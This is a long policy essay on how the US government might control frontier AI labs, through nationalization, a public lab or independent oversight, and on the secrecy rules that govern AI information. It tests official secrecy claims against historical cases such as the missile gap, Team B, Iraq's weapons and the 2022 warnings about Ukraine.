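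Altman was defending a contract that had angered customers and some of his own employees. If elected governments should decide how the military uses AI, then OpenAI was right to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause. He also hoped the deal would calm a dispute that had raised the prospect of nationalizing the whole industry. Casey Newton, a journalist quoted in Futurism, concluded that Altman did not want a takeover, at least not then. Altman's remark may be sincere, but he risked little by making it, since he thought the project unlikely.

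Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. At an investors' conference in early March, he said that technology companies would cause their own nationalization if they took away white-collar jobs and also refused to serve the military. He expected left and right to unite against the industry. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Palantir's main AI product relies on other companies' frontier models, including Claude, and that losing one would force Palantir to rebuild parts of its system in the middle of contracts. Karp therefore benefits when labs fear the government enough to keep supplying their models.

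By June Karp was predicting full nationalization within two years, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, named in the title, wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Trump has since ruled out nationalization, though the two years in Karp's forecast don't end until mid-2028.

### Control without ownership

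Under soft nationalization, the government can vet a lab's customers, require clearances for its staff, decide who gets scarce computing power and reserve the right to delay a release, all without taking the lab over. The Cairo Review's essay describes how these measures might build up. Officials would first require reports and tests to learn what the labs are doing, then make some training runs or releases conditional on their approval, and then bring the labs into classified development and give them priority for chips and electricity. According to the essay, this process is already under way in the United States, and a formal takeover would follow only if it fails or a crisis intervenes.

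Gradual control keeps several labs competing, lets the government drop measures that don't work, and lets companies keep the civilian customers who tell them what their models get wrong. But because each step is small, Congress may never vote on the whole arrangement. A government can also reward cooperative labs at the expense of better ones. jhallard points out that officials can see benchmark scores and completed checklists but will struggle to tell which lab is likely to lead in six months, so labs may work toward whatever officials can measure.

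Sudden interventions also drive foreign customers away. A foreign hospital that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June would have a reason to prefer a Chinese open-weight model, which US officials cannot switch off. According to the Cairo Review's essay, this effect will undermine the aims of the people who want tighter control.

### One central project

A single project would end the competition between American labs, so they would no longer have to cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. It could also protect one set of weights instead of several. But it would remove every domestic competitor and give a few officials control of all frontier development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leans against centralization, mainly because of that concentration of power, and finds the effects on racing and security harder to predict. Pooling all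 the computing power might ease the pressure to race by lengthening the lead over China, or it might provoke China into a larger effort of its own. A single site would be easier to guard, but a successful theft would expose all of the project's work.

The project's secrecy would add to all these problems. Researchers outside it could not reproduce its results, and there would be no competitor to expose a mistaken technical choice.

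### Public ownership

People who want public ownership don't necessarily want security agencies in charge. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the labs if investors abandon them. They note that a frontier model loses its lead within months and that Chinese and open-source competitors give similar models away, so the labs may never earn a lasting profit. The government would split the labs in two, with national laboratories under congressional oversight developing the models and local or regional utilities running them on regulated terms.

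This plan answers part of Thierer's objection, since the government would step in only after private investors had given up on the labs. It also replaces military secrecy with openness, which makes it less alarming to rivals. Its weak point is that the government might lose many of the labs' staff, because Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Public ownership would not by itself prevent political misuse either, because Congress could underfund the labs or let a president fill them with loyalists.

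In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that a few unaccountable men control a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should seize it without paying them or waiting for a collapse. He points out that outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. This is a good argument for opening the labs to inspection, but it doesn't show that a government would be more truthful once it owned them.

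Ackerman's legal route is also doubtful. He proposes to use the Defense Production Act, whose existing powers let the president direct contracts and production. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A seizure by presidential order would first give the labs to the executive branch, including the security agencies whose ties to the industry Ackerman considers dangerous.

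### A public lab beside the private ones

The government could build its own lab instead of intervening in private ones. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued for public AI on national security grounds in 2024, partly because a government that relies on a few contractors for an essential technology is vulnerable to them. With its own researchers and computers, the government could develop models for jobs that companies refuse or find unprofitable. It would also have staff who could judge what the companies tell it. Schneier and Sanders name smaller public AI labs that already exist in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore.

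Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* compares a public AI lab to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public electricity company. During the First World War, the United States began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals to make nitrates for explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, but Congress turned him down and later put the site under the TVA. The comparison is imperfect because a dam keeps producing the same power for decades while a model falls behind within a year, so a public lab would need new money for every generation of models.

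A government lab would probably trail the leaders, at least at first, but it could still do much useful work, since many government tasks don't require the newest model. It would not make the private labs' models less dangerous or harder to steal, so it can't replace supervision of those labs. Who controls the government lab also matters. A civilian science agency could publish its models and serve universities, while an intelligence service would be tempted to turn the lab into a secret project.

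### Private labs under independent oversight

The last option is to keep the labs private but make them answer to an examiner that neither buys their models nor wants to use them against another state. The examiner would have a legal right to test new models and inspect security, and Congress would define what it could order a company to change. This would interfere less with the labs' research than the other forms of control, and the labs would still compete with each other. A rival state would also have less reason to fear a safety inspector than a military program.

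The examiner would struggle to stay both competent and independent. It would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and might depend on those companies for information. A president could also pressure it to harass a lab that had criticized him, so its head would need protection from dismissal and the lab would need a right to appeal. Even a good examiner would leave the labs' owners with great wealth and influence, and could not determine who wins a race with China.

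Some investors and officials favor a narrower instrument, the golden share, which Kim mentions. It gives the government a veto over certain decisions without most of an owner's rights. A veto limited to releases that threaten public safety could complement an examiner's work, but a vaguely defined veto would let officials bargain over anything, because the company would never know when they might use it.

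The table compares the five forms with the present American arrangement of private labs and mostly voluntary cooperation. "Meets" means a form would reduce the danger, and "worsens" means it would increase the danger. These ratings are judgments, and the details of a law could change several of them.

| | Concentrated power | Racing | Lost competence | Political misuse | Weaker innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
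| Soft nationalization | Worsens, unless Congress and civilian agencies share control | Worsens | Worsens as demands grow | Worsens | Worsens somewhat |
| One central project | Worsens most | Meets it between American labs, worsens it between states | Worsens | Worsens most | Worsens most |
| Public ownership | Meets it for private owners, worsens it for the state | Depends on whether civilians run the labs | Worsens, especially after a seizure | Worsens | Worsens |
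| Public lab beside private labs | Meets in part | Little change if the lab is civilian and open | Meets | Little change | Meets in part |
| Independent oversight | Meets in part | Meets in part | Little change | Meets in part if the examiner is protected | Little change |

A government can combine forms of involvement. An independent examiner and a civilian public lab would work well together, because the lab would train people who understood frontier models and did not owe their careers to the companies. Soft nationalization is harder to combine with independent oversight, because the agencies that direct a lab's work have a reason to want favorable reports about it.

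The least controversial forms of government involvement also take the longest to set up. Congress has to pass a law, find money and confirm appointments, while a Commerce Department letter takes effect the same day. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the main danger for the United States is that the government will leave the labs largely alone until a crisis and then improvise. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a president would use whatever powers were available, and most of those now belong to the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence services.

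## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and by what rules?

A president who uses emergency powers against a lab may be acting on evidence that only his advisers and the company have seen. Officials and companies can both refuse to show it to anyone else, but under different rules. Officials rely on an executive order, several statutes and a judge-made doctrine, while companies rely mostly on trade secret law and contracts.

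### Classified information

President Obama set out the main American rules for classifying information in 2009 in Executive Order 13526. An official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be "serious", and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Only officials with authority from the president or an agency head can classify something new. But anyone who repeats the information in another document must copy the marking, and this copying accounts for nearly all classification decisions.

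Agencies grant clearances after a background investigation. They also divide some sensitive material into compartments, so people with Top Secret clearances can't open every Top Secret file. An engineer who loses a clearance has little chance of winning it back in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the decision belongs to the executive branch.

The official who classifies information sets a date for its secrecy to end, normally within 25 years. Records of historical value then lose their protection automatically unless the agency obtains an exemption, for example to hide the name of a human source. Anyone may ask for an earlier review and appeal a refusal to a panel from several agencies. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, but an outsider who receives a fully redacted page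 can't tell whether they followed this rule.

These rules apply only to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A lab's own research doesn't become classified just because it is dangerous. But the government can classify its own tests of the lab's model and any work the lab does for it under contract.

### Patents and nuclear secrets

Two older laws let the government restrict information that private people create. One is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office shows defense agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency objects to publication, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. The number of orders in force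 passed 6,000 in 2022, according to Patent Office figures that the Federation of American Scientists collects. The law has little effect on a lab that keeps a training method as a trade secret, because the lab files no patent application for it.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, making information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays secret indefinitely unless the Department of Energy decides to release it.

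The government tested this rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court had ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a secret that a citizen has assembled from public material.

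That gap in the law matters for AI because a language model could piece together scattered public facts much as Morland did. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration have tested Claude for this danger since 2024. But Congress has passed no "born secret" rule for AI research itself. Such a rule would face the same constitutional doubt and be hard to enforce in a field where thousands of people in many countries publish their work.

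### Refusals in court and under the Freedom of Information Act

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit by claiming the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department concerned must make the claim personally. A judge then decides, sometimes without reading the evidence, whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. If the case can't continue without the evidence, the judge may dismiss the whole suit. The privilege can cover facts that are widely known. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already identified the country.

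Outside a lawsuit, most people who want government records use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request an agency's records without giving a reason. Exemption 1 lets the agency withhold properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Not every secrecy statute qualifies, and the Justice Department keeps a list that marks some on which courts have disagreed.

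In national security cases the two exemptions often overlap. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence relied on both when it withheld parts of a letter from two senators. For both, the court asked whether disclosure would improperly reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to a case summary from the Justice Department (2025).

An agency can also decline to confirm or deny that a record exists. An unsuccessful requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. The agency must justify each refusal, usually in a "Vaughn index" that describes the withheld records without revealing them. Judges can read the records in private, but they tend to defer to officials' predictions of harm. The process is also slow. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, received only 13 requests in the third quarter of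 fiscal 2026 but had a backlog of 144, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026).

### What companies may keep to themselves

FOIA doesn't apply to companies. A lab can keep its training methods and unreleased models private as trade secrets for as long as their secrecy gives them commercial value and the lab takes reasonable steps to protect them. No panel reviews the decision to keep them secret after 25 years. A competitor may discover the same method independently, but it may not steal the method or persuade an employee to break a promise of confidentiality.

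Labs use non-disclosure agreements to bind employees to secrecy. OpenAI's departing employees also risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped these terms in May 2024 after they became public. Federal law protects an employee who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but building a dangerous model may not break any law. A 2025 California law partly fills this gap by protecting certain frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks.

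A lab also decides which outsiders may test an unreleased model, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The Associated Press points out in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that large companies can limit independent evaluators' access or choose not to use such evaluators at all. Outsiders know even less about how labs use their models internally. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this gap throughout their study of the subject.

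FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, protects most of what a lab gives to an agency. Courts used to require officials to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amounts individual stores received from food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Almost everything a lab gives an agency about an unreleased model would qualify.

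The newspaper's side can still cite a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which generally lets an agency withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects. How much this helps depends on what judges count as harm. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, rules that ONCD proposed in 2026 would let companies mark their submissions as confidential, apparently for ten years.

Companies with publicly traded shares have to reveal more, but securities law makes exceptions for national security. Under section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, an agency head authorized by the president can issue a written directive excusing a company from keeping accurate books and accounting controls, to the extent needed to cooperate on a national security matter. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must send the congressional intelligence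 committees an annual summary. The exception doesn't permit a company to defraud its shareholders, but shareholders may never learn that it was used.

Other securities rules keep classified information out of public filings and let the attorney general delay a company's report of a serious cyberattack, initially for up to 30 days. More labs may soon come under these rules. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) mentions reports that two leading labs are preparing to sell shares to the public.

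### When a company briefs an agency

Suppose a lab tells the NSA that its new model can break into a common type of router through a flaw that the NSA knows a foreign military is already exploiting. The resulting report contains the lab's trade secrets and the agency's intelligence. The lab can't publish the intelligence, and a federal employee who reveals the trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. Someone who requests the report under FOIA has to overcome Exemption 1 for the intelligence and Exemption 4 for the lab's information. If a journalist asks about the report, the lab and the government can each cite their obligations to the other.

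Labs have good reason to want the government to promise confidentiality. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, considers the confidentiality terms of President Trump's June 2026 order critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further. Without those terms, a lab might refuse to show the government its most dangerous model, and officials would then know less. But the government can keep a lab's source code private and still publish that it tested the model and whether the lab fixed the problems the government found.

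### A secret rule for new models

The same order shows how a public policy can come to have secret rules. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered" and lets developers help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get a model next. It leaves the details to a voluntary framework that officials had 60 days to design, and states that these provisions do not authorize a mandatory license.

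Officials finished the framework by 1 August but declined to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmark and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

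Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against abuses of executive power, requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order allows secrecy only about the benchmark, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had acknowledged it and shared it with companies. Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to four kinds of records.

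On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The records were:

- the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5;
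- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which officials cited as the record on their legal authority, withheld under Exemption 5;
- 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model, withheld under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

Exemption 5 protects certain internal and privileged government communications. The 28 messages involve both state and company secrets, much as the router report would, because officials said they had identified the partners from confidential customer lists. Even if a judge found that naming the partners would not harm national security, the government could withhold the names as business information.

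The claim about the framework itself is harder to accept. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, yet in August the White House had described the document as unclassified. That description may have been careless, or officials may have classified the text later. The 2009 order allows them to classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's leadership. In its letter, the government also predicted "grave damage" to national security, which is the standard for neither Secret nor Top Secret.

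Exemption 5 applies more readily to a draft than to a finished policy that companies have already discussed with officials, although its protection for presidential communications can also cover final documents. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

If an agency fails to publish a general rule that the law required it to publish, it normally can't enforce that rule against people who had no notice of it. That protection is less useful here because the framework is officially voluntary and the biggest labs have seen at least a draft. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair if labs believe that refusing would bring another order like the one of June 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much choice the labs have without seeing the text. Conner also asks whether the framework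 stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that would affect Britain's AI Security Institute.

Secrecy can also favor large companies, because smaller developers can't prepare for rules they haven't read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Leicht regards the administration's moves toward secrecy as improvised, not malicious, but notes that part of each move usually remains in place.

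De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise borrowed from export control. Export rules have long set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. AI is a harder case because a developer who knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. That risk justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the passing score, but not the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or the way to contest a decision.

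### Who sees what

These rules let each group see different information about frontier AI. The table shows what each can usually see, though an individual official or employee may see much less.

| | Model capabilities | Foreign programs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Their own unreleased models and test results; rivals' models mostly after release | Public sources, attacks on their own systems, and whatever agencies share | Their own in detail; others' if someone reports them |
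| Agencies | Models that developers submit, and classified test results | Intelligence reports, which may be incomplete or wrong | What companies report and investigators discover |
| Legislators | Testimony, company reports and briefings | Classified briefings, mostly for the intelligence committees | Public accounts, briefings and evidence they subpoena |
| Public | Released models, and tests that companies or institutes publish | Published models and papers, official summaries and leaks | What companies, courts and journalists reveal |

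Labs don't necessarily see everything about their own models. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), by the editor of Tech Policy Press, says that labs learn their own scores on the government's benchmark, but that developers without clearances may not. The public sees no scores. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to reveal whether a review took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but nobody outside could compare that remark with the results.

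The federal testing center, CAISI, used to publish some evaluations but stopped in 2026. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The lack of published evaluations may therefore be partly due to a staff shortage or politics rather than a secrecy rule.

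Members of Congress don't need clearances to see classified information, though their staff do. But they depend on agencies for briefings, and most members see less than those on the intelligence committees. Legislators asked in August why the center had stopped publishing. They can also subpoena a lab's records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill that would require more incident reporting.

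Incident reports don't always reach the public. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but exempts the reports from public-records requests. Sometimes the public gets only an official conclusion, such as the White House's statement in December 2026 that AI discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

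### Good reasons for secrecy, and too much of it

Some of this secrecy protects people. If the CIA published what it had learned from an engineer inside a Chinese lab, the Chinese authorities might identify the engineer. A list of unrepaired software flaws would help attackers until manufacturers fixed them. Laboratory instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret for much longer, because human vulnerabilities can't be patched like software. A test can also lose its value once its questions are public, since developers may train models on the answers.

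These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. A flaw usually needs protection for weeks or months, while a spy may need it for life. Officials can usually release the general finding and withhold the dangerous detail. But hiding both is easier, and officials who are unsure have reason to do it. They can lose their jobs or go to prison for revealing a real secret, but are rarely punished for classifying something harmless.

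Several officials have admitted that the government classifies too much. In 2004 Carol Haave, then a deputy under secretary of defense responsible for security, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. The true share could be well below these estimates, because neither came from a random sample and Kean had read about a single subject after the event, when some old secrets no longer mattered. Still, both had seen far more of the material than their critics, and Haave had no obvious reason to exaggerate her own department's failings.

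The appeals panel, which reviews actual documents, has released additional text in most of the cases it has decided since 1996. This shows that agencies often defend secrecy that other officials consider excessive. People probably appeal the refusals they find most doubtful, though, so we can't conclude that most secrets are unnecessary.

The office that oversees classification estimated that the system cost the government about $18 billion in fiscal 2017. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators in 2022 that flaws in the system were harming national security by slowing the exchange of information. In AI, that delay could leave a hospital or a small software company exposed to an attack that officials with security clearances already know how to stop.

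## How did secret security claims fare once the records were opened?

Officials can classify too much and still describe the secret evidence truthfully. Checking whether they did requires comparing their claims with the evidence once it comes out. Declassified files, official inquiries and later events allow this for a handful of claims since the 1940s, nearly all of them American.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

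In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The following month, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

The journalist Fred Kaplan found no solid evidence for the figure of 500 Soviet missiles, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection the CIA published with the declassified files. The agencies had earlier predicted 500 Soviet bombers. CIA economists undermined that forecast by studying the planes' tail numbers, which suggested that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. Air Force intelligence then in effect kept the figure of 500 but applied it to missiles.

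Outsiders could see Sputnik and hear the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boast in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. They also heard one American defense secretary testify that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and his successor say a year later that there was no gap. They did not know how little evidence the intelligence agencies had. In April 1960 a secret working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range.

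The State Department's Office of the Historian, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, has published the secret estimate that the agencies approved in February 1960. A later CIA history compares its forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
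| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The US forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, made less than a year and a half earlier, was 35 to 50 times too high. The next estimate, in August 1960, contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer because they started from different assumptions. They did poorly on shorter-range missiles, however.

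Two new sources settled the matter. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel secretly working for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies' estimate that September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 and predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963. The first range was still somewhat high, but the second included the true figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

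The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, leaked the new figure in the Washington Post four days later. The public learned of the mistake after about four years but waited half a century for much of the evidence. The CIA cleared its internal history for release in 2011, and the agency's *What was the Missile Gap?* introduces 189 newly declassified documents.

The CIA now calls the old estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, it conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but mainly blamed the shock of Soviet successes. Fear of a large Soviet force was reasonable when satellites could not yet rule one out. But a forecast of 140 to 200 launchers implied much more knowledge than the agencies had.

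### Team B, 1976

Some of President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. They proposed giving outside experts the same secret data and letting them write a competing assessment. The CIA's director turned them down in 1975. The next year Ford had to fight off conservatives in his own party to stay in office, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and a new director agreed to the experiment. The outside experts became known as Team B.

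The team that studied Soviet aims concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. The conclusions soon leaked to newspapers, but readers could not see the data behind them.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* endorsed the idea of outside review and found some of Team B's technical criticisms valid. But it found that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of expert opinion. The committee did not try to judge which team was right about the Soviet Union.

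Better evidence came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concluded from declassified records that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong. A contractor had also interviewed former Soviet officials for the American government, and these interviews became public 33 years after Team B wrote its report. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study, which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The officials' accounts fit Garthoff's conclusion, though retired officials have reason to remember themselves as cautious. The interviews also suggest that the CIA's regular analysts had misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking.

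Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the bad habits Team B identified, such as rivalry between agencies and studying each Soviet weapon in isolation, still distort American assessments. That may be true even though the team's conclusions were mostly wrong. Its members had full access to the secret data, but their sponsors had chosen people who already believed the CIA was complacent.

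### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks at senators' request, and Congress voted to authorize war days after receiving it.

The public saw a shorter version that left out many of the doubts. In the full text, the agencies admitted that "we lack specific information" on many important aspects of Iraq's programs, as The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* notes. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the nuclear conclusion. Outsiders had some contrary evidence. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and by March 2003 had found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, and its search teams found no stockpiles either.

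The Senate Intelligence Committee published more than 500 pages on the Iraq intelligence failure in July 2004. It found that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The committee blamed groupthink, which had kept analysts from considering that Iraq might have dismantled its weapons (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*).

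In March 2005, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman concluded that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly everything they had said about Iraqi weapons before the invasion (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The agencies had obtained little new information after the inspectors left Iraq in 1998. The commission found that analysts interpreted what little evidence they had on the assumption that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing the weapons (RFE/RL, 2005). Much of the case on biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story.

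The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured the analysts, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Analysts who know that a war is coming may also hesitate to challenge the case for it, even if no one tells them not to. The finding is therefore less decisive than The New York Sun's *The Robb-Silberman Report* claims. In 2008 the Senate committee added that some of the Bush administration's claims had gone beyond what the agencies believed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

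These answers came within two and a half years, much sooner than for the missile gap or Team B, because the United States had occupied the country and could search it.

### A secret accident report

The case that established the state secrets privilege began when an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948 during a test of secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force declared under oath that releasing it would endanger national security, and refused to show it even to the trial judge. The widows won in the lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report.

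Judy Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, came across the declassified report in 2000. The Center for Effective Government's *Government Lied in Landmark Secrecy Case* (2003) describes more than 250 pages of documents pointing to poor maintenance and training. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the secret project had nothing to do with the cause of the crash. The documents mentioned "secret electronic gear" but gave no details.

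The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it declined. They then sued for fraud. Government lawyers replied that facts which look trivial today might have been sensitive fifty years earlier, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not committed fraud. The lawyers' argument has some force for technical details of a bomber that could carry nuclear weapons, but little for the finding that mechanics and officers had made mistakes, which was what the widows needed. A judge could have removed the technical details and given the widows the rest.

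The government has since invoked the privilege in at least 900 cases, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The first claim was weak, which shows what can happen when a judge accepts a claim without reading the evidence, though it doesn't show that the later claims were also weak.

### The warnings about Ukraine

At the end of October 2021, the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, sent memos to Kyiv warning of a possible Russian invasion, according to NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*. In November, the Americans showed European allies maps of where Russia would place its artillery and its ground, air and naval forces, according to a Stars and Stripes (2022) report published on the day of the invasion. In December, an unnamed American official told the press that the offensive could come as soon as early 2022 and would involve 100 battalion groups and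 about 175,000 troops. On 18 February, President Biden warned that Russia would attack within the week. Russian troops crossed the border early on 24 February, and The Intercept (2022) notes that Biden was right.

Outsiders could check part of this. Satellite images showed the troops gathering, along with the support units they would need for an invasion. Estonia's foreign intelligence service predicted in its public annual report that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022) quotes the report as adding that they would then need only a political decision.

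That decision was the part outsiders could not see, and many doubted it would come. President Zelensky feared that public talk of a bigger war would cause panic. *How CIA and MI6 warned of Russian invasion*, a summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that in November he sent a senior security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that Washington was using it to pressure Russia. The invasion also surprised many German policymakers. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels describes a dispute over whether Germany's intelligence service failed to warn them strongly enough or they failed to listen.

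People had reasons to doubt the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. They remembered that the intelligence on Iraq had been wrong, and some press reports had predicted an attack on 16 February, when none came. American intelligence agencies later assessed that Putin had made up his mind almost at the last minute, so the autumn warnings were about a plan he might still have dropped. Jones (2026) writes in *Out of the Shadows* that American officials published his plans in order to deter, or at least disrupt, the attack. If they had deterred it, many people would have concluded that the warnings were false.

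Russia's invasion of Ukraine confirmed the American warning within four months, though most of the secret files behind the warning remain closed. American officials had misjudged how well each army would fight, however, and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

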